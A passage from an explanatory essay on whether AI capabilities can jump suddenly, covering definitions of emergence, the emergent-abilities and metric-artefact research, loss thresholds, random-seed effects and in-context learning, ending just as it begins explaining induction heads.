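$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Self-improvement raises the effort because AI helps with the research, while a compact method would lower the difficulty. Byrnes expects a very sharp rise in capability because of the lower difficulty, and thinks it would happen even if the effort stayed the same. He argues that the important step would already be over by the time an AI could do excellent research on itself.

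Evidence for one cause is therefore not evidence for the other. METR's finding that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is about effort, and would hold even if no compact method existed. AI Impacts says that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything around them, so a loop in AI research might fade as the remaining problems became harder. The two causes could also work together. If AI agents found a compact method, a sudden leap would follow a long period of gradual acceleration.

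## What emergence means in large models

AI could also leap without a new idea, if larger models of the kind companies already build are enough. People usually discuss this possibility under the name "emergence", but they use the word for several things. Only one meaning implies a jump, which is that an ability appears sharply and unpredictably as models grow. The word can also mean that a whole behaves in ways its parts don't, or that nobody designed an ability.

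### Behaviour that the parts lack

In physics and biology, emergence usually means that a whole behaves in ways its parts don't. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known statement of the idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we could work out the rest of science from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

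His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips between the hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it would. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never flips. The laws governing these molecules are the same for left and right, but in a large enough molecule handedness becomes a lasting property.

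The change across this series is gradual. Anderson also discussed abrupt changes, such as the one that makes a metal superconducting, but these are perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of an infinitely large system. Superconductivity was hard to predict because it was hard to derive from the fundamental laws, not because it appears abruptly. Physicists had all the laws they needed for 30 years before anyone explained it.

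No single parameter of a language model can translate a sentence, so translation is emergent in this sense. It would still be emergent if translation had improved smoothly as models grew. An explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives ant colonies and market prices as other examples, and quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau as saying that emergence is "the rule rather than the exception". A concept that applies so widely can't distinguish systems that leap from systems that don't. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which many simple components follow local rules and produce order without outside coordination. That definition concerns how the order arises, but it doesn't require a jump either.

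### Abilities nobody designed

CSET calls every ability of a neural network emergent because nobody designs those abilities directly. Engineers design a car part by part, so somebody can explain what each part does. A neural network starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers. Programmers write the procedure that trains it, but they don't enter facts such as that apples grow on trees. This is a fair description of deep learning, but it makes "emergent" mean little more than "learned".

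Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in the research. Two are nearly opposites. Some researchers mean a property the model has without being explicitly trained for it, and others mean a property it picked up from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni would call the second kind "learned properties".

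They also asked how one could show that a model can do something it didn't learn from its data. This would require showing that nothing in the training text could have produced the ability. That is impossible when a company keeps its data secret, and even for public data they knew of no way to trace an output to everything that might have contributed to it. ChatGPT's early chess moves, for example, were plausible but often illegal, as one might expect from a model trained on many chess records.

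Their objection is a good one, but the mathematics of 2026 requires a distinction between an ability and a result. The model cannot have copied its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because nobody had written one down before. But its general ability to do mathematics has an obvious source in the large amount of mathematics it was trained on.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the sense of "emergence" that most AI researchers now use. The paper defines an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". It adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

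CSET points out that the paper's formal definition leaves out suddenness, which the rest of the paper clearly requires. Without it, the definition would cover any slow improvement. Professional basketball players can do things they couldn't do at age five, but nobody would call their skill emergent for that reason.

Wei and colleagues counted an ability as emergent if models scored near the level of random guessing until some scale and then well above it. Random guessing would score 25% on a test with four choices per question and close to zero on arithmetic problems. They mainly collected results that others had published, from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and then had to answer a new question without further training.

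All these models are now obsolete, so the sizes below are history and say nothing about what today's models need.

| Task | Models | Largest size still near chance | Next size tested, well above chance | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 2 |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
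| The same exam | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 39 |
| Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

The last column shows a weakness in this evidence. Gopher's leap on the exam comes from comparing one model with another 39 times its size, with no Gopher model in between. Rogers and Luccioni thought that intermediate sizes would probably reveal a smooth transition. The results show that the ability arrived somewhere in that range, but not how sharply. The arithmetic results locate the start of the rise much more precisely. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that some of the sharpness may also come from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

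They also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. Any numerical cut-off for "near random" would have been arbitrary, so two of them classified the tasks by eye and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed. Twenty-five tasks first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and more did so with PaLM. Many others improved smoothly, and on dozens no model did better than guessing. The emergent tasks followed no clear pattern. Their proportion was high among tasks on analogies and word meanings but fairly low in arithmetic, the most famous example of emergence.

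Word in Context is especially relevant to whether a leap needs a new idea. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on it when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change. Its versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger version's improvement is good evidence that greater size was enough.

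Smaller models sometimes have abilities that larger ones lack. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and changes in design as possible reasons. Similarly, a method for training models to follow instructions at first helped only at about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how a model is built and trained, and better methods can lower it. Chance may also play a part, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the time at which a model acquires an ability depends on its random starting values.

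### Why surprising abilities worried safety researchers

Being able to predict a model's loss but not its abilities creates a practical problem, which Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described a few months before the paper by Wei and colleagues. Scaling laws let companies calculate what they must spend to reach a given loss, which makes a large training run a safer investment, so they go ahead with it. But they can't use the same calculation to predict which abilities the model will have.

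In one example from Ganguli and colleagues, the gap between model sizes is unusually narrow. Google's models were asked to write programs to solve given problems, and the share that worked rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size. If a dangerous ability behaved like this, such as CSET's example of suddenly being able to find and exploit critical software flaws, developers could test every smaller model and find nothing. The abilities that Ganguli and colleagues plotted were harmless, so their graphs support this worry only by analogy, but nothing about the curves suggests that dangerous abilities would behave differently.

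They also described abilities that a model has but nobody has noticed. Users can type anything into a language model, so its developers can't test every input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right prompts could make it discuss any subject. Researchers likewise discovered only after training that models solve mathematical problems much better when asked to reason step by step. Such a discovery can look like a sudden advance, although the model hasn't changed. Developers could detect a sudden jump in ability as models grow by training models at closely spaced sizes, but they would find a hidden ability only by trying more prompts.

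### What complexity scientists want to see

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that AI researchers use the term "emergence" without its most important scientific requirement. They say a system must reorganise itself so that a much shorter description is enough to predict what it does, which they call coarse-graining. Water flowing through a pipe is an example that requires no abrupt change. An engineer can predict the flow from the water's mass and pressure without following individual molecules, because the molecular details make almost no further difference.

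They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case:

1. **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly to a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
3. **Compression:** the system forms a shorter internal representation and uses it.
4. **Novel bases:** it finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many things.
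5. **Generalisation:** what it learned for one task helps it with different ones.

Language models are a hard case for emergence because their training puts so much into them. A quartz crystal gets its electrical properties from many identical units that follow simple rules, and nobody selected the units for that purpose. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, the complexity comes from the environment or the data, and training adjusts each parameter individually. A language model's good performance might then just reflect what was in its training text, so researchers have to look inside the network to establish emergence.

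A possible example is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. This would count as compression, and it involved no increase in scale. But another study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues thought the evidence that the model used it was weak. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adopts much the same standard and notes that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued.

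Krakauer and colleagues also consider a program that works only once its final part is in place. Its performance would jump, but they wouldn't call the jump emergent. The missing component in the breakthrough argument is like that final part, so an AI system could leap without any emergence in their sense. Their definition is better for studying what happens inside a model, but for someone worried about a sudden dangerous ability, the jump matters either way.

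They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which does "more with less" by adapting a few concepts through analogy to solve many different problems. Physicists, for example, use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but can't turn one into another, so it is capable without being intelligent. In 2025 they thought language models had shown emergent abilities at best. They contrast the models with people, who can reorganise how their brains represent a task within minutes of hearing an explanation, while monkeys need long training to reach the same result.

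In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail this test. In a classic experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army among several mined roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to divide the rays in the same way, aiming several weak ones at the tumour from different directions. When nobody told participants that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. Expertise is often narrow too. Expert radiologists, for example, are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture. Kilov concludes that general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no compact method behind them.

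He argues convincingly that people rarely notice an analogy by themselves. But when the experimenters told participants to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one version and 76% solved it at least partly in another. That fits the claim that a few words can redirect human thought. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since complicated the AI side of the comparison. According to Alpöge, Claude helped carry an argument about function fields over to whole numbers, which is the kind of analogy Krakauer and colleagues admire. However, such an enormous proof is hardly a case of doing more with less.

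### Addition under each definition

Everyone in this debate accepts that accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply between the two largest GPT-3 models, but whether the ability is emergent depends on the definition of emergence.

Wei and colleagues report that three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters, although the 175-billion-parameter model was more reliable. They put the threshold for four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. Yet when researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at just 40 million parameters. The BIG-Bench classification also splits arithmetic tasks, listing several called "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly and one called "modified arithmetic" as emergent.

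For the complexity scientists' definition, the best evidence comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added whole numbers below 100. The models appear to represent each number a by its place on a line and on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. For a dial with period T, the position is

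$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

To add two numbers, the model in effect turns the dials. For 27 + 35, the dial with period 10 starts at 7, moves forward by 5 and stops at 2, which gives the last digit. The dial with period 100 moves from 27 to 62.

To test whether a model uses the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark interfered with its calculation. For a problem such as 40 + 35, they would replace the model's internal state for 40 with one built only from the line and dial positions for 27, which take nine numbers to describe, and measure how far its output shifted towards 62. At its strongest, this had about 86% of the effect of copying in the full internal state for 27. So a short description captures most of what matters for addition, as Krakauer and colleagues require. Another group has argued that these models rely on a collection of heuristics instead. Kantamneni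 and Tegmark also examined finished models, so their experiment can't show whether the dials formed suddenly or gradually as models grew.

| Definition | Is GPT-3's three-digit addition emergent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The whole does something its parts can't | Yes | No single parameter can add |
| Nobody designed the ability | Yes | GPT-3 learned it by predicting text |
| The training data gave no basis for it | Unproven | Text from the web contains sums |
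| Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Yes | Accuracy rose from below 1% to 80% |
| It appears sharply and unpredictably | Disputed | There was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and only fully correct answers counted |
| A compressed internal mechanism explains it | Plausible | Other models use dials for two-digit sums |
| It is emergent intelligence | No | A calculator can add too |

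Two people could therefore accept every measurement and still give opposite answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating emergence as a hypothesis about a specified series of models and a specified measurement, not as an explanation. For GPT-3, the claim would be that the share of three-digit sums answered fully correctly rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Experiments still need to determine whether the underlying skill improved as abruptly as that share did.

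## Whether the jumps come from the way scores are computed

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two model sizes, but accuracy counts a sum as right only if every digit is right. An answer with one wrong digit scores the same as a completely wrong one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules like this can create an apparent jump, called a metric artefact, while the underlying skill improves smoothly.

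Their argument starts with a single token. If the loss on the correct token is ℓ, the model gives that token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now suppose that a correct answer needs L tokens and that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

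| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of mistakes fell steadily, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task. Longer answers make the effect stronger. When an answer is 50 tokens long, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time gets 0.5% of answers fully right, and one that gets each token right 99% of the time gets 61%.

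Multiple-choice tests create a jump in a different way. On a two-option question, a model gets no credit when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.49, and full credit at 0.51. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge. A wrong carry, for example, can spoil several digits. But the formula still fits GPT-3's addition scores well. It implies that −ln(accuracy), which is 2.53 at 8% accuracy and 0.22 at 80%, is proportional to the loss per token. The loss on the answers would therefore have fallen about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold. Extending this power law between loss and model size down to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 0.6%, and GPT-3's smaller versions did score below 1%. A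 single smooth curve is therefore consistent with all the published figures.

The scoring rule can explain why accuracy stayed near zero for so long, but not why the loss on addition fell so much faster than the loss on text in general. Under the 2020 scaling law, thirteen times the compute reduces a model's overall loss by only about 13%.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic. They gave two solved examples to four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. When the correct answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Performance on this measure improved steadily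 with model size.

The test covered only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the data can't show what happens between those two sizes. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 needs only one correction but is wrong by 7,000. They add that some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular.

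The next test used published results from BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks that Wei and colleagues had searched for emergent abilities. If the abilities really appeared abruptly, they should do so under most reasonable scoring rules. But at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. Exact string match requires the output to match the target perfectly.

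This is good evidence that scoring matters, though the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. The criterion behind the count of five was also strict. It divides the range of scores by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues report that the result had to exceed 100 for a case to count as emergent. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

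Schaeffer and colleagues could also rescore some of Google's LaMDA models, because BIG-Bench had published the models' outputs. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when they calculated the Brier score instead. This result became the most disputed part of the paper.

For their last test, they tried to create emergence where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they switched to a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

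The vision experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a convincing jump, though not that this happened in any particular language model. They still make a sharp curve weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability unless somebody has checked it with another measure. Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Progress that a small test misses

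A short test can make a weak ability look absent. On a test of 100 problems, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model with a success rate far below that will usually score zero. A model that solves one problem in a thousand, for example, has about a 90% chance of scoring zero.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. They concluded that the jump disappears even with accuracy as the measure. Berti and colleagues object that their graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Both descriptions of the graph are accurate, since the smaller models had some ability and the largest was still much better.

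Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured much smaller abilities by asking the same question again and again until the model got it right, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on the 5,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 5,000. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that included naming a film from a row of emoji, a standard example of emergence. Even the largest model succeeded only about 0.26% of the time, which an ordinary test would probably record as zero. But the success rates, some of them around 1 in 100,000, rose steadily with size. (Hu and colleagues had to remove films with titles such as "It", since a model that produces enough random words will eventually say "it".)

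Even with more precise measurement, success rose faster than the simple formula allows in five of eight tasks that tested whether models could follow strange patterns in their prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps, each improving at its own steady rate, can't explain this, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain and progress slows. They suggest that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A formula based on this idea fits the data better, which is not very surprising, since it has four adjustable numbers instead of two. Each task had only 20 questions, so the acceleration itself needs to be confirmed on larger sets.

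Averages can also hide progress. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted multiple-choice questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The average stayed flat while these changes cancelled out, then rose sharply when both groups improved together.

### Crossing a threshold

The formula for long answers is one case of a more general pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* expresses it as

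$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where A is the measured success rate at scale s, Z is an underlying score that varies from one attempt to the next, and τ is the level needed for success. Z can improve smoothly while A stays near zero, rises quickly and then levels off near 100%.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. If the height of her jumps varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time when her average is 90 centimetres, 16% at 95 centimetres, 50% at 100 and 98% at 110. The change would be even sharper if her jumps were more consistent. Her jumping improves gradually, but a coach who recorded only whether she cleared the hurdle would see a sudden improvement.

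The example also shows why people disagree about the word "mirage". The athlete's strength improved gradually, but she couldn't clear the hurdle before and now she can. To someone who cares whether she clears it, the change in her success rate is as real as the change in her strength.

### When only a fully correct answer is useful

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied to his critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks, exact match is the score people want to improve. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the person who asked.

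Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, but he doesn't think all emergence is an artifact of measurement, because many real tasks, such as long chains of reasoning, require every step to succeed. The formula that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to attribute the jumps to the metric therefore also describes how a system becomes useful at such tasks. On a task of 100 steps, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

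*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation round and works out how long a task a model can finish. If every step is right with probability p, and one error means failure, the number of steps a model completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps if it gets each step right 90% of the time, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a short test, but lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects its own mistakes. Today's agents often do, so they can complete somewhat longer tasks than it predicts.

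The length of task a model can complete, H, is a smoother measure than its success on one particular task. Halving the error rate roughly doubles H, so if the error rate falls exponentially, H grows exponentially with no break in the trend. Each particular job still goes from impossible to routine quite quickly, so a company that needs one of those jobs done will experience a jump even though measurements across many task lengths show ordinary progress.

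### Whether a smooth measure gives a forecast

A smooth measure would be most useful if people could use it to predict a jump. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, though he called it an open question. In the 2022 work, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while their test scores stayed at chance, but he and his co-authors couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. He accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly across models trained at closely spaced sizes. Even so, people couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve, and he says that some behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the compute.

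*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the critics, clarified one reason why a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. It covered five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer only with the wrong options on the page, as a multiple-choice test does.

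Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires forecasting the probability a model gives to every wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong one 4%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, in line with a smooth trend, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

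The 2024 work also found that the Brier score doesn't restore predictability, because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. This weakens the earlier claim that a change of metric reveals "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement. Even if scores improve smoothly across past models, they may not predict the next model's score well.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

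Some jumps remain when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a more gradual one. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task in which models convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size, and several partial-credit metrics rise at the same point. Berti and colleagues also cite modified arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, and translation between French and English.

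The translation example is weaker than it looks. Researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in a translation with those in a human version. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that it can still be a sharp metric because it multiplies the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Even a three-word sentence that matches the human version perfectly can score zero, because it contains no four-word sequence.

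Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. For the main comparison, they saved three of the models about every 43 billion tokens of training and tested every saved version.

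On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score started to climb. These four covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, with one dataset of each in English and one in Chinese. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same score, so a small model with a lot of training could match a larger one with less.

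This explains why an ability can seem to need a certain scale. If the ability requires a loss below some threshold η, the scaling law L = aC^(−b) + c implies that it requires compute of more than

$$C = \left(\frac{a}{\eta - c}\right)^{1/b}$$

To check whether the scoring method caused the jump, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score, where lower is better. Both showed a turning point at the same loss. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but they argue that this early improvement meant nothing, because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. For example, with four options, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75.

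They suspect that the LaMDA result has the same problem. The published scores make sense only if somebody divided them by the number of options, and on that assumption only the largest LaMDA model did better than an even guess on the four tasks. The smaller models' apparently smooth improvement would then come mostly from learning to guess evenly. This is a good objection, but it depends on an unconfirmed assumption about how the scores were calculated.

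Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then climb gradually, which is more a bend in the curve than a jump. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that abilities emerge unpredictably than that they emerge sharply. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Berti and colleagues note that the link between loss and ability is a correlation, and they describe a case in which it did not hold. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training the same 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions became equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version trained with English gained eight percentage points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never showed a similar rise.

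Loss can also change abruptly when researchers measure it on one kind of text instead of averaging over all text. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after thousands of repetitions. Above the threshold it learned them, and the loss changed sharply. The proposed explanation is that a small model has limited room, which training fills with whatever reduces the loss most. Once the model is big enough to cover the most useful patterns in web text, learning the biographies becomes the best use of the remaining room. A scoring rule can't explain this result, although the data were artificial.

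### Luck between training runs

A third explanation is that sharp jumps come from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, identical except for the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting values. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

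As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose more gradually. Anyone who trained a single model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. No run succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

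The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, replaced the last layers of each with different random numbers, and continued training them on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. One group scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A model three times the size almost always learned the format.

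This makes both sides of the dispute partly right, since an individual model can really have or lack an ability while the probability of having it changes smoothly. The experiments used small or partly rebuilt models, and nobody can afford to train a flagship model 80 times, so we don't know how large the effect is in frontier models. If it is large, a company could test one model, find no dangerous ability, and then train a second model of the same size that has one.

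According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the flat line followed by a sharp rise that is typical of a sudden jump. However, the models differed in design and training data, so any jumps might have happened at different model sizes and been hidden by averaging.

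### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different reason to doubt emergence. Most of the original tests put solved examples in the prompt. A model can work out what to do from these examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Lu and colleagues suggested that many supposedly separate abilities are this one skill applied to different tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

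According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without giving them solved examples. The models did only slightly better than guessing, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can pass from memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

The Basque experiment offers some support for this account. The version trained without English quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, before its multiple-choice scores fell behind. In-context learning seems to sustain performance on many tests.

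But this account doesn't explain away the jump. If in-context learning itself improves abruptly as models grow, it could make dozens of test scores rise together, and a sudden gain in one general skill would matter more than sudden gains in dozens of unrelated ones. Lu and colleagues explain where the scores come from, while Schaeffer and colleagues explain why they rise sharply, so either explanation could be right without the other.

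The experiment is also out of date. Berti and colleagues doubt that its results apply to newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which reason through a problem before answering. Leading models now solve difficult problems from a plain request, so it is no longer plausible that they need solved examples to do more than remember facts and follow grammar. Their success doesn't show whether the smaller models of 2022 had reasoning abilities of their own, so the result still stands for those models.

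### Whether we would see a leap coming

Schaeffer concluded from the 2023 work that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The paper is more cautious. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly says it is not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

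The broader conclusion would follow only if people knew beforehand which smooth measure to watch and what level mattered. This is easy for addition because anyone can count wrong digits. Barak points out that for a task such as running a company or breaking into a well-defended network, we may not know how to divide the task into simpler parts until a system has already done it. Underlying progress on such tasks could therefore be smooth and still surprise everyone.

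The dispute has established that a sharp rise in a test score is, by itself, poor evidence of a sharp change in the model. It has also become hard to argue that every jump is an artefact of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

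These findings don't help much in judging whether a new idea could cause a leap, because the experiments compare models built by broadly the same method, and a smooth curve for that method can't rule out a better one. But the way scores are computed could make such an idea look more dramatic than it was. If a new method raised the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%, its success rate on tasks of 100 steps would rise from almost zero to more than a third, and many people would probably see that as a breakthrough in intelligence.

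## Abrupt learning inside neural networks

A scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden, but sometimes a network learns so quickly that even the loss changes abruptly. Researchers study these cases by saving copies of the network throughout training and examining their parameters. They have mostly done this with small networks and artificial tasks, because analyzing a network this way requires a lot of manual work.

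### Induction heads

The best-studied case of abrupt learning in real language models involves a mechanism for continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every token, an attention head computes weights that determine how much information to take from each earlier token. These weights form the head's attention pattern.

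Suppose a text begins "Ada Flint met Bo Marsh, and then Ada". A reader who has never heard of Ada Flint can still guess that the next word is "Flint". A transformer can make the same guess by combining two heads:

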